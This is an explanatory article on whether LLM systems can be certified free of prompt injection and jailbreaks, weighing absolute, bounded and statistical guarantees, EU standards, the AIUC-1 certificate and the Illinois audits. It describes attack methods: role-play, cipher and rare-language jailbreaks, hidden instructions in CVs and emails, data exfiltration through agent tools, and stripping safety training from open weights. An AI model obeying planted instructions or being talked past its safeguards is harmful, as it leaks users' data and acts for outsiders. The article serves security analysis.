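# Can LLM systems be certified free of prompt injection and jailbreaks?

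## What are prompt injection and jailbreaks, and what does it mean to be free of them?

Prompt injection and jailbreaking are two ways to attack software built on a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. In a jailbreak, the person using the software gets it to do something its developer tried to block. In a prompt injection, someone else plants text where the software will read it, such as in a web page or an email, and the software follows that text as though its user or operator had written it. Neither attack requires breaking into a computer, and a few sentences of plain English can be enough. Anyone about to give such software access to an inbox or a bank account has good reason to want a guarantee against both.

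### One sequence of tokens

An LLM is a neural network, a large set of adjustable numbers that developers tune on huge amounts of text until it predicts well how a text continues. It handles text as tokens, which are short chunks, often a word or part of a word, each with its own number in a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, the network computes how probable each token in the vocabulary is as the next one. The surrounding software picks one, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the network again, building the reply one token at a time. The pick usually involves chance, so the same input can produce a refusal in one run and a full answer in another.

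After this first stage of training, a network will continue any text. Developers then train it further, rewarding the outputs they want and penalising the ones they don't. This gives the model a tendency to refuse some requests, such as for help with a weapon, but no programmer has written code that forbids the answer.

Several people contribute to the text that the model continues. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a survey of how attackers construct prompt injections, divides this text into a system prompt, a user message and data. The system prompt holds the standing instructions of whoever runs the application ("You are a helpful financial assistant"). The data can be anything the application fetches, such as search results, documents, emails or the output of other programs. All of it reaches the model joined into one list of numbers. Simon Willison, the developer who named the attack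 in 2022, illustrates the consequence with a translation app in *Prompt injection* (2025), a collection of his posts. The app tells the model to translate whatever follows into French. When a user types a request to talk like an 18th-century pirate instead, the model does so.

AI companies publish an order of precedence for instructions. As Damianakis and Psounis summarize it, the model trainer's hard rules come first, followed by instructions from the platform, the application developer and the user, in that order. Web pages, retrieved documents and tool outputs have no authority. Model developers train models to respect this order, and the models mostly do, but nothing inside a model enforces it.

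### Who attacks whom

Suppose a developer trains a model not to swear. A user asks for a string of curses, and the model refuses. The user then asks for a scene from a play in which a sailor stubs a toe, and the model writes the curses. This is a jailbreak, though a trivial one, because the user got around the developer's rules to get something the user wanted.

The sailor exploits competing objectives, a term from the taxonomy of attacks on AI by NIST (2025), the US standards agency. Training rewarded the model for following instructions and playing roles, but also for refusing some requests, and the attacker sets these goals against each other. Other techniques exploit gaps in safety training. A model may handle a rare language or a simple cipher well even though its safety training contained hardly any examples in that form, so a request that fails in English can succeed when translated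 or encoded. Attackers also automate the work, using a second LLM to write attempts, read the replies and revise. They would most like to find a universal jailbreak, a single technique that unblocks a wide range of forbidden behaviour.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (David C, 2025), written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives an example of prompt injection in which a recruiter has an LLM score CVs against a job description. One candidate hides a line of text in their CV instructing the model to approve it for interview. If the model complies, it has followed an order from an outsider with no access to the recruiter's system, and the victim is the recruiter, who is the user here.

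Prompt injection can happen by accident. Willison reports a chatbot that used a piece of software's documentation to answer questions. When somebody asked it about the meaning of life, it replied in the character of a witty gerbil, because its search step had fetched release notes that contained a sample prompt about pretending to be a gerbil.

Sources define these terms differently. NIST, like Damianakis and Psounis, also uses the term "direct" prompt injection for cases where the user overrides the application's instructions, as in the pirate example. The CV example is then "indirect" prompt injection. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) reserves the term for attacks by third parties, which separates prompt injection from jailbreaking most clearly. The UK government's *AI Insights*, updated in March 2026, counts a user's attempt to reach data they have no right to as prompt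 injection, and describes jailbreaking as a more comprehensive attack on the model's core constraints. So a vendor who promises protection from "prompt injection" could mean several different things. An attacker can also combine the two attacks, for example with a planted web page whose text overrides the user's request and defeats the model's safety training.

The distinction is still useful because the two attacks call for different defences. A jailbreak asks for something forbidden, which a filter can at least look for. An injected instruction may be an ordinary request that is harmful only because of who wrote it. For example, the head of sales might legitimately write "Forward the latest sales figures to this address", but the same sentence in a stranger's email is an attempt to steal data. Willison therefore warns buyers that a detector trained on jailbreaks may miss such instructions.

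### From bad answers to bad actions

A chatbot that only talks can do limited damage to its user, but an agent can do more. An agent is a program that runs an LLM in a loop and gives it tools. The model outputs a request to use a tool, for example to search the inbox. Ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the sequence as new tokens, and the model continues from there, perhaps with another request. Every round can bring in text that strangers wrote and change something in the world. Keeping that text out is rarely an option because reading web pages, emails and database records is part of an agent's normal work, as *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) points out.

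OpenAI describes the danger as a combination of a source, which is a way to influence the system, and a sink, which is a capability that becomes harmful in the wrong context. Text planted in an apartment listing can make a research assistant recommend the wrong apartment. An agent with access to the user's whole mailbox can follow text planted in an email and send the user's bank statements to the attacker. David C tells designers to assume the worst case, that whoever can plant text can directly use every tool the model can call.

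Sometimes an attacker does not need to plant anything. In June 2026, Willison (2026) relayed reports that hackers had taken over prominent Instagram accounts by asking Meta's AI support bot to link the accounts to new email addresses. Meta had given the bot the power to do this, and Willison doubted that the attack even qualified as prompt injection.

Damianakis and Psounis cite a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that found more than 12,000 planted instructions, or about one per 100,000 addresses. They also cite a measurement by Google in which malicious ones rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. An attacker can also email instructions directly to a target, so the risk is not negligible even though planted instructions are rare on the web.

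### The model, the system and its safeguards

Claims about safety should therefore specify whether they cover a model or a system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, illustrates the difference with GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing, web access and connections to other applications. A full definition of an LLM system also includes its permissions, the data it draws on and the people who operate it. The same model can be harmless in one system and dangerous in another. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) concludes that nobody can assess safety properties apart from the surrounding system. It adds that the company that owns the system often rents its model from another firm, which may update the model without asking.

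Safeguards, the measures meant to stop misuse, sit at many points in such a system. The usual layers are these:

- Developers train the model to refuse forbidden requests and to give the system prompt more weight than fetched text. Some also remove dangerous material from the training data.
- Operators write rules into the system prompt and mark fetched text as untrusted.
- Classifiers, which are separate AI models that label inputs or outputs as allowed or forbidden, check what goes into the main model and what comes out.
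- Engineers restrict the tools, files and network addresses an agent can reach, and run its code in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment. Ordinary software enforces these limits whatever the model outputs.
- The agent pauses for a person's approval before a sensitive step such as a purchase.
- Providers verify who their customers are and cap the number of queries.
- Staff and automated monitors search the logs for attacks, ban accounts and close holes.

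Companies layer defenses in the hope that each layer will catch what another misses. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* draws the layers as slices of Swiss cheese, with holes in different places. But the holes may line up, and NIST cautions that a detector built on an LLM can fail on the same inputs as the model it guards. Companies look for weaknesses by red-teaming, which means attacking their own system or inviting others to, and many pay outsiders who report one.

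Human approval is also weaker than it looks. Willison reports a study by Anthropic, the maker of Claude, in which 1,053 paid testers each encountered one clearly dangerous command during a coding session. Only 13.6% refused it. Anthropic's "auto mode", a classifier that reviews each action before its coding agent Claude Code carries it out, would have blocked 89% of the commands, but still let through about one in nine.

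Most of the layers exist only while a company hosts the model itself. Once it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the network, anyone can run the model without the classifiers, query caps or monitoring. Safety training offers little protection at that point. Researchers spent $200 to strip it from Meta's Llama 2 while keeping the model's abilities, according to AI Frontiers' *Can We Stop Bad Actors From Manipulating AI?* (2025). A guarantee about a hosted system would therefore not cover the same model on somebody else's computer.

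### Three claims that sound alike

People who call an LLM system "secure" against these attacks may mean that the model never misbehaves, that the system never causes a certain harm, or that nobody has yet found an attack. Each claim requires different evidence.

That the model never misbehaves is a claim about every possible input. Damianakis and Psounis write the attacker's problem as a search for the text *x* that makes success most probable:

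sup over *x* of Pr[the response achieves the attacker's objective, given *x*]

Here "sup" is the highest value that any text can reach or approach, and the claim is that this value is zero. Nobody can establish that by trying every text, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^250 different texts of just fifty tokens. There may be no successful attack among them, but ruling one out would take a different kind of argument.

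The claim about the system can hold even when the claim about the model fails. In June 2026 OpenAI released Lockdown Mode, a ChatGPT setting that restricts outgoing network requests. Willison reports that, according to OpenAI, planted instructions can still reach the model and distort its answers. The setting is meant to stop private data from leaving afterwards. It makes sense only because OpenAI named a specific harm, data theft, and it does not help a user who worries about bad advice. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which draws lessons for AI from past man-made disasters, treats safety claims in general as limited in this way. They cover all the states of a system and its surroundings that the analysts foresaw, and experience can refute them but never establish them absolutely.

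A system can also be unsafe even when the model behaves well. In August 2026 the security researcher Johann Rehberger got Claude Code, running in auto mode, to run malicious code from a downloaded archive in 80% of attempts, by his own count. Willison first classified this as prompt injection, then accepted a reader's correction. The model had carried out its task in an environment that Rehberger had booby-trapped, without obeying any planted instruction.

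Earlier that month, Anthropic had published a test in which an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, made 720 prompt injection attempts against Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. Rehberger's attack does not contradict that result, because the firm had tested something else. When nobody has found an attack, that shows only that the methods people had tried by then failed. In another trial, about 2,000 people sent some 6,000 emails to an AI assistant to try to extract a secret, and all failed. Willison took this as a sign that attacks had become much harder, which seems right, but he still advised against relying on such an assistant where an injection could do irreversible damage.

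The question is whether anyone could certify that no jailbreak or prompt injection will succeed against a given LLM system. The answer depends on whether the certificate has to cover every attack, only attacks of one precisely defined kind, or only the rate at which a stated sample of attacks succeeds.

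## What would a certificate have to state, and what do existing ones vouch for?

Take an email assistant that reads a user's inbox and attachments, answers questions about them, drafts replies and can send mail. A useful security certificate for it would contain:

- a specification, which describes the behaviour that must not occur
- a threat model, which sets out who attacks, what they can see and change, and how many attempts they get
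- a boundary, which lists the components that belong to the certified system
- the evidence
- the changes after which the certificate no longer holds

A vendor who promises only that the assistant is "secure against prompt injection" has provided about half of the first item. The rest is hard to provide, and harder for LLM systems than for earlier kinds of AI.

### The forbidden behaviour

Before chatbots, researchers who studied attacks on machine learning mostly worked on classifiers, such as programs that assign a label to a photo. The attacker altered the photo slightly and won if the label changed. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, use this older problem as their point of comparison. A typical rule let the attacker change each pixel by at most 8 out of 255 brightness levels, and anyone could count the wrong labels.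 Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, write the problem as a formula:

δ\*(*x*) = max over *x′* in *C*(*x*) of *d*(*f*(*x*), *f*(*x′*))

Here *x* is the original photo, *C*(*x*) is the set of altered photos the attacker may use, *f* is the model, and *d* measures how far apart two outputs are. For a classifier, *d* can be 0 if the label stays the same and 1 if it changes. A certificate for that photo is then a proof that δ\* equals 0.

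A proof requires *d* and *C* to be specified, and there is no generally accepted way to specify either for LLMs. *d* is difficult because two replies can differ in every word and do the same harm, or differ only in a number that decides whether a set of instructions works. Schwinn and colleagues point out that people disagree about what is harmful, partly because of their culture and values. Some replies also fall between a refusal and a harmful answer, such as those that agree to help but get everything wrong. Rando and colleagues add that non-experts struggle to tell whether bomb-making instructions would work.

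Early studies got around this by searching replies for fixed phrases. Later ones mostly used another LLM as the judge, which is circular. If a developer builds the same judge into the product and blocks every reply it flags, the product gets a perfect score by definition. An attack can also fool both the model and the judge, so testers record a successful attack as a failure. Some judges make the opposite error and count any reply that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if the reply is harmless. Schwinn and colleagues cite studies from 2024 in which LLM judges were often only slightly more accurate than random guessing. Newer judges are probably more accurate, but testing with them is still circular.

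Harm also depends on who is asking. A tester hired to probe a company's server and a thief who wants to rob it may send the same request, and only the tester should get help. A rule based on text alone can't distinguish them. A rule about single replies can't stop an attacker who splits a forbidden request into innocent-looking questions and combines the answers. And a user who pastes in a harmful passage and asks the model to repeat it will get harmful output without having found any real weakness.

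Rando and colleagues discuss the opposite view, held by some researchers, that jailbreaks are conceptually simpler than attacks on photos because certain outputs, such as instructions for explosives, should not appear in any context. The reply is that the same knowledge can be expressed in many ways, including through the split-up questions. This seems right, even for very narrow rules. Ordinary software can enforce an exact rule against printing one particular password, but a user could ask for the password spelled backwards.

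Prompt injection is easier to specify, at least when the harm is an action. Rando and colleagues note that the attacker's goal is often clear, such as getting the system to send an unauthorised email, and that testers can check whether the email was sent. But if the user tells the assistant to do whatever their landlord's email asks, following the email's instructions is the task, and somebody has to decide how far that permission extends.

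Schwinn and colleagues recommend measuring one type of harm at a time. They object to benchmarks that merge concerns such as copyright, fairness and toxicity into one score, partly because some developers never trained their models to avoid reproducing existing text. A merged score rates such a model as less secure for doing what its developers allowed. The same advice suits certificates, since a buyer can check a claim about leaked mail more easily than a claim about harm in general.

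An assistant that refuses every request would satisfy a specification made up only of prohibitions. The certificate would therefore also have to state what the assistant must still do, and Rando and colleagues think usefulness is as hard to measure objectively as harm.

### The attacker and the evidence

The set *C*(*x*) made sense for photos because the correct answer depended on the input. If an attacker replaces a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog, the label should change, so researchers required the altered picture to stay close to the original. A jailbreak's output is forbidden whatever text came before it, so there is no original to stay close to, and researchers almost always let the attacker use any text. They treat planted instructions the same way, since an attacker can hide them in unrelated text or spread them over several turns of a conversation.

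A certifier could impose a limit anyway, for example by considering only attacks that add a short, fixed-length passage to the start of a request. Rando and colleagues favour such well-defined problems for scientific work because researchers can measure progress on them. But a real attacker has no reason to respect the limit. The photo problem was itself a simplification, and Rando and colleagues wrote in early 2025 that it remained largely unsolved after a decade of work.

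The threat model must also state what access the attacker has. An attacker with white-box access can inspect the model's weights, while one with black-box access can only send inputs and read the replies. An attacker who holds a copy of the weights can also retrain the model. For the email assistant, the certifier would have to decide whether the attacker is a stranger who can send mail, a criminal who has taken over a colleague's account, or the user. These attackers have different access, so a safeguard against the stranger may not stop the criminal.

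A successful attack gives a lower bound on δ\*, since the worst case is at least as bad as what the attacker achieved. A mathematical certificate gives an upper bound, because it proves that no permitted attack can exceed that bound. Computing δ\* exactly is intractable for most practical networks.

The lower bound was informative for image classifiers because automated attacks could generally break any undefended model completely. A defence that survived them in a careful test had therefore made the model harder to attack. Both papers report that in early 2025 automated attacks on LLMs were still less effective than skilled people. Such an attack may therefore fail because it is weak rather than because the defence is strong. The upper bound is a bigger problem. Even for image models, most methods for proving one could not handle large datasets or needed a lot of extra computation, and LLMs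 are bigger and take far more complicated input.

Many certificates rest on documents, a third kind of evidence. An auditor reads policies, interviews staff and checks logs. This can establish that a company tested its assistant and assigned someone to deal with the results, but it gives neither bound.

### The system and how long it stays the same

A certificate that names only "the email assistant" is too vague. It needs to list the model version, settings, filters, tools, permissions and data sources. One of those sources is the inbox, which changes with every new message, so the certificate can specify that the assistant may read the inbox but not what future messages will contain.

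The other parts change too. Rando and colleagues complain that companies update closed models without announcing it, often to block a newly reported attack. These patches protect users, but outsiders can no longer tell which version they tested. If an attack that worked last month fails today, they also can't tell whether the company made a general improvement or only filtered out that attack.

When the European standards organisation ETSI (2026) launched a specification for continuous assessment of AI systems, it argued that audits at a single point in time are no longer sufficient for systems that keep changing. A certifier therefore has to decide which changes void a certificate. If every edit to the system prompt does, the certificate may last only a few days, but if only a complete redesign does, customers may end up relying on a certificate for a product that has changed substantially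 since it was assessed. It would be reasonable to require a new assessment whenever the system gets a new model version, a new tool, a wider permission or a new source of outside text.

### Three certificates for one assistant

An absolute certificate is a statement that no successful attack exists. For the email assistant it could read:

> No message, attachment or request, from anyone, can make this assistant act against the instructions of its user or operator.

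One successful attack of any kind, at any time, refutes the claim that a system is free of prompt injection and jailbreaks. The claim includes no version number and no limit on the attacker, so it would have to remain true after every update and against every technique invented later.

A bounded certificate is a statement that no attack of a precisely defined kind can succeed:

> Version 4.2 of this assistant sends mail only to addresses the user has approved on the confirmation screen, whatever text the model reads or writes. This guarantee assumes that nobody has taken over the user's device or the mail server.

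A single email to an unapproved address refutes the certificate's claim, as long as the device and the server were intact. The claim would still hold if a planted message made the assistant lie to its user, if an email to an approved address contained the wrong attachment, or if a user approved a criminal's address by mistake. The certificate could therefore be true while customers lose data in a way it doesn't cover. The evidence for such a limited claim is much easier to get. If ordinary software outside the model enforces the rule, the certifier has to examine that software and the ways around it. The vendor could then replace the model without weakening the argument, provided the new model has no other way to send mail.

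A statistical certificate is a statement, with a confidence level, that attacks drawn in a stated way succeed at most at a given rate:

> With 95% confidence, at most 1% of attacks drawn at random from collection T, with one attempt each, make version 4.2 of this assistant send private mail to an outsider.

Testers could support this sentence by drawing 299 attacks independently at random from T and finding that all of them fail. If the true success rate were above 1%, the chance of no successes in 299 draws would be below 0.99^299, or just under 5%. One successful attack the next day would not refute the sentence, since it allows for a success rate of one in a hundred. A larger random sample from T with a success rate clearly above 1% would be strong evidence against it. The claim would also lose its support if the testers had picked attacks that were easy to block instead of drawing at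 random.

Real attackers don't draw at random from T. Even if one did, and the true attack success rate were 1%, 300 independent attempts would give a 95% chance of at least one success. A low rate can therefore be poor protection against an attacker who can keep sending emails.

### European law and standards

A single successful injection against the email assistant would not refute any certificate or audit discussed from here on. The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring a property of the system itself. Its Article 15 applies to high-risk AI systems, a legal category including software for screening job applicants, such as the CV scorer in the previous section, but probably not an ordinary email assistant. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires these systems to hold up when "unauthorised third parties" exploit weaknesses to change how they behave or what they produce.

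This is a fair description of prompt injection. It fits jailbreaks less well, because a user who talks a system out of its rules is not obviously an unauthorised third party. The article also sets no measurable level. Providers must ensure an "appropriate level" of cybersecurity and take measures against manipulated inputs "where appropriate". A successful attack would be a reason to investigate but would not by itself prove a breach. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in these provisions and those for general-purpose models. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*, the article will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to the products under Annex I.

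The Act leaves the technical detail to standards. Once the EU has formally accepted a standard, authorities presume that a company following it complies with the matching part of the law. The draft for the cybersecurity part of Article 15 is prEN 18282, published by the European bodies CEN and CENELEC as *Artificial intelligence* (2026). According to its introduction, nobody can eliminate all cybersecurity risks, and the document "does not provide guarantees against all possible attacks". The aim is mitigation in proportion to the risk. A provider that can't reasonably implement a particular technique may use another and justify the choice in its technical documentation.

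The draft has clauses on the system's operating context, the attacker's assumed knowledge, adversarial testing, acceptance criteria and the points in a product's life that trigger testing. These correspond closely to the parts of a certificate, so a provider that followed them would at least have to document most of those parts. Some of the draft's vocabulary comes from earlier work on image classifiers. It defines an adversarial example as an input with a "small perturbation" compared with a typical one, which fits altered photos but few jailbreaks. It defines direct and indirect prompt injection separately.

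DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the German standards institute's entry for the draft, lists a public enquiry that ran until 15 July 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a temporary measure that lets AI Act standards skip the usual formal vote if the enquiry goes well. If the vote is skipped, comments from the enquiry, including any objection that a test clause is too weak, are held for the next version.

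ETSI's standard EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), covers AI systems in general. ETSI adopted it on 8 December 2025 and gave national bodies until 30 September 2026 to adopt it as their own. Its thirteen principles range from staff training to the disposal of old data. One provision reads like a security property because it requires developers and operators to ensure that systems are designed to withstand adversarial attacks. But it doesn't specify which attacks, or how often a system may fail.

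The other provisions mostly describe work that people must do. They must keep an inventory of assets, record changes, limit the system's permissions to what it needs, and warn customers about threats that developers can't resolve. The baseline requires testing before release ("shall") but only recommends using independent testers and retesting after a major update ("should"). Operators may also consider the cost of a control and their own tolerance for risk, and ETSI reminds them that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems despite the controls. A company could therefore meet the baseline while knowing of an unsolved injection problem, as long as it had told its customers.

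A standard also needs a method for checking whether a company meets it. In January 2026, the trade association techUK reported in *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* that ETSI was still developing that method for this baseline.

### Certificates that companies can already buy

To be certified under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, a company must show an auditor that it runs an AI management system, with policies, assigned responsibilities, risk assessments and regular reviews. The auditor does not need to attack any product. Certification has some value, since a company that never assesses its risks is unlikely to find its weak points, but the certificate contains no claim about how the email assistant responds to a hostile message.

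AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, comes closer to assessing the product itself. The firm behind it, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, certifies, audits and insures agents. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association that lists these certificates in a public registry, the programme includes quarterly red-teaming and an annual review of operational, legal and technical controls. The firm's staff first help the customer close gaps. The Alliance says they then test the agent in production against threats such as prompt injection, data leakage and unsafe tool calls, and that an independent audit of the evidence follows. BSI, the British standards and certification company, audits the operational controls, according to its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*.

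AIUC-1 certifies a set of tests together with a management process. Retesting every quarter is a sensible way to handle frequent updates, although a vendor can change its model the day after a test. The firm has a reason to want accurate results because its insurance business may have to pay when an agent fails, but it also earns money from customers who want to pass.

BSI presents the certificate as a way to show that agents are safe, secure and reliable "enough" for business use, which is easier to defend than a claim that they are free from attacks. A pass mark alone doesn't give a buyer enough information to turn the test results into something like a statistical certificate. The buyer would also need to know how the testers chose their attacks, how many they made against which version, and how many succeeded.

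### The Illinois audits

Illinois has gone further than other US states by requiring third-party audits. The comparable laws in California and New York do not require them. The governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* says the audits start on 1 January 2028 and accurately calls them compliance audits.

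The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version that passed the state Senate, applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Each developer must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. Once a year, an outside auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with it, lists any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The public gets a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

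The bill's definition of catastrophic risk is more precise than "harmful". Such a risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or expert-level help with a biological weapon. The theft of a bank statement is far below this threshold. The definition also excludes information that is publicly available elsewhere in a similar form.

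Even for catastrophic risks, the auditor compares the developer's conduct with its framework and its other duties under the law. The framework must cover how the developer uses third parties to assess whether its safeguards work, but the bill sets no maximum success rate for jailbreaks. A developer could pass the audit with a known jailbreak in its model, as long as it had handled the problem as its framework described.

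## Why would every large, complicated system have an exploitable flaw?

None of the certificates and audits available today amounts to a claim that every attack on a system will fail. Many security specialists would add that nobody could honestly make that claim about any large system, with or without AI in it. Their argument is older than chatbots and rests on three premises:

1. Flaws multiply with size and interactions. Programmers make mistakes at some rate, and a system with *n* parts has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs of parts that can interfere with each other. Ten parts form 45 pairs, and a thousand parts form 499,500.
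2. Tests cover only a sample of what a large system can do, so some flaws survive them.
3. An attacker needs one surviving flaw, while a defender has to close them all.

It seems to follow that a patient attacker will always get in. If so, no LLM system can be certified absolutely secure, regardless of how its LLM works.

### Complexity as the enemy

In the best-known statement of the argument, *A Plea for Simplicity* (1999), the cryptographer Bruce Schneier called complexity the worst enemy of security. Every option, function and interface that a company adds to a product gives analysts more to check, and the product also interacts with other products. For years, people assumed that only programs facing the internet, such as mail servers, needed to be secure. Then viruses began to spread through Word documents, and people learned that a bad printer driver could compromise a whole Windows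 machine. CVs similarly became a security risk once recruiters had LLMs read them.

Schneier also explained why the usual cycle of testing and fixing works badly for security. A tester can check that a product does what it should, but security depends on what an attacker can't make it do. He exaggerated when he wrote, "No amount of beta testing can uncover a security flaw." Testers find security flaws all the time, but testing a large system can't show that none remain.

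Schneier and Vance (2025), in *Complexity Is the Worst Enemy of Security*, restated the principle that complex systems are both easier to attack and harder to secure. Schneier (2022), in *Security and Cheap Complexity*, passed on an explanation of why companies rarely build simpler ones. For most of history, a more complex device cost more to build. With computers, it is often cheaper to program a complicated general-purpose chip to imitate a simple device than to design the simple device. LLMs extend this pattern. A recruiter who wants CVs scored rents a model that can also write poetry and computer code, because a narrow program would cost more to develop.

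### Anderson's calculation

Ross Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) put numbers on the argument. Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, imagined a large product such as Windows 2000 with a million bugs, each of which takes an average of a billion hours of testing to find. Paddy works for the Irish Republican Army and wants to break into a British Army computer. He has a day job, so he can search for bugs for only 1,000 hours a year. Brian, who defends the computer, has the source code, dozens of PhDs and the help of allied governments, so he can test for 10 million hours a year.

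Let *N* be the number of flaws and *T* the average number of hours each takes to surface. If a flaw is equally likely to surface in any hour of searching, the chance that it stays hidden for *h* hours is exp(−*h*/*T*). Someone who searches for *h* hours, with *h* much smaller than *T*, therefore finds about *Nh*/*T* flaws. The chance that a defender who searches for *H* hours has found one given flaw is

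1 − exp(−*H*/*T*)

With Anderson's inputs this gives:

| Searcher | Hours | Flaws found | Chance of having found one given flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paddy, 1 year | 1,000 | 1 | 0.0001% |
| Brian, 1 year | 10 million | about 10,000 | 1% |
| Brian, 10 years | 100 million | about 95,000 | 9.5% |
| Brian, 460 years | 4.6 billion | about 990,000 | 99% |

In the paper, Brian finds 100,000 bugs in the first year, with a 10% chance that Paddy's is among them. Those results would need 100 million hours, ten times what Anderson gave him, so either the inputs or the results are wrong. Correcting the results makes the argument stronger. Anderson wrote that Brian would find Paddy's bug after ten years, by which time Paddy would have nine more. With the stated inputs, Brian would have less than a 10% chance of finding even that first bug by then.

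Anderson concluded that an attacker with very moderate resources "can break anything that's at all large and complex". This conclusion depends on the number of flaws, *N*. Paddy needs *T*/*N* hours on average to find a flaw, and Brian needs about 0.69 × *T* hours for an even chance of finding the same one. Brian therefore has to search about 0.69 × *N* times as long as Paddy. This is hopeless with a million flaws, but with ten the ratio is only about seven, which a government could easily manage.

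Anderson considered three things that might reduce the attacker's advantage. If only 1% of the bugs matter for security, Paddy needs a hundred volunteers, or trading partners on a grey market, to find one a year, but Brian's chance of having found the same bug is still 1%. A single fix might remove a family of bugs, as when a new compiler (the program that turns source code into machine code) eliminates one type of memory error. Or designers could make the security-critical part of the system so small that testers can find all its bugs. Specialists had understood this last approach since the early 1970s, but Anderson expected market pressure to work against it, because platforms compete for developers and strict security makes applications harder to write.

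### Are there few enough flaws to run out?

The argument is an induction. Every large system that people have examined closely had flaws, so the next one probably does too. That is good evidence about typical software, but it doesn't prove that a flawless large system can't exist. (Whether mathematics rules out perfect defence for LLMs is a separate question with its own theorems.)

Security researchers disagree about whether vulnerabilities, meaning flaws an attacker can exploit, are sparse or dense. If they are dense, fixing one achieves little because the attacker can use another. If they are sparse, each fix removes a noticeable share of them, and defenders might eventually fix them all. Anderson's model assumes that vulnerabilities are dense, that all are equally hard to find, and that the software never changes. In practice, attackers and defenders probably both find the easy ones first,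 which helps Brian, the defender, but software updates add new ones, which helps Paddy, the attacker.

Recent evidence suggests that software has more undiscovered bugs than it seemed to. For years, engineers have looked for bugs by fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of semi-random inputs and watching for crashes. Google's free OSS-Fuzz service does this continuously for open-source projects. Anthropic regularly has its models look for bugs in about a thousand of these projects. With a single run at each of roughly 7,000 entry points, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, both early-2026 models, each caused a crash in 150 to 175 cases, or a little over 2%, even though fuzzers had already tested the code.

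Fuzzers also miss whole categories of flaw. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with logic bugs, in which software breaks the unwritten rules of how it should work, for example by showing one customer another customer's invoice. Nothing crashes, so a fuzzer gets no signal that anything went wrong. Jailbreaks are similar, since a model that explains how to make a weapon is running normally.

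Some people doubt that AI has fundamentally changed the situation. In an online discussion of *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, the creator of the popular fuzzer afl-fuzz estimated that fuzzers and related tools had already automated at least 80% of vulnerability research. The world coped with the tens of thousands of bugs these tools found in critical software.

Anderson's model gives a less obvious answer. Suppose AI multiplies both men's searching by the same factor *k*. In a year Paddy finds about *k* flaws, and each has a chance of exp(−*k*/100) of having escaped Brian. The number of flaws that only Paddy knows is therefore about

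*k* × exp(−*k*/100)

Without AI this is about 1. It rises to 9 when *k* is 10 and to 37 when *k* is 100, but falls to 0.05 when *k* is 1,000. Faster searching helps the attacker at first, but it helps the defender once Brian has found nearly all the bugs. The calculation assumes that somebody fixes the bugs as fast as Brian reports them, which Anderson doubted even without AI, and that the fixes introduce no new bugs.

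It is harder to say whether the supply of jailbreaks could run out. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the company met a goal of building an internal method for finding jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for successful attacks. The comparison covered the classifiers that guard against help with biological weapons. So Anthropic now has many more hours of search than before. But nobody has a good estimate of *N* for jailbreaks, or even an agreed way to count them, since a hundred wordings of one trick could count as one flaw or a hundred. Developers also keep replacing the model, and a new model may have flaws the old one lacked.

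### Software with a proof

A defender can also use formal verification instead of searching for flaws one at a time. Someone states mathematically what a program must do, then proves that the program does it. Another program, the proof checker, verifies each step. The proof covers every possible input rather than a sample, so it directly challenges the argument's second premise.

The classic example is seL4, an operating system's kernel, the core program that controls every other program's access to memory and hardware. Its developers proved that its roughly 10,000 lines of code behave only as the specification allows, which rules out crashes and the memory errors that attackers most often exploit. Later proofs covered the separation between the programs running on it. The proofs assume that the hardware works as modelled and that certain parts, such as the start-up code, are correct. They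 don't cover secrets leaked through the timing of operations. The work took 20 person-years, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026).

seL4 is a weak counterexample to the complexity argument. It is tiny next to the 35 million lines of Windows 2000, and its designers kept it small so that they could verify it, which is the last way Anderson gives to avoid the problem. The main subject of the same Anthropic publication is a stronger counterexample. Anthropic and its partner Theorem had Claude write machine-checked proofs for 123 existing open-source libraries (packages of code that other programs reuse), whose developers hadn't designed them for verification.

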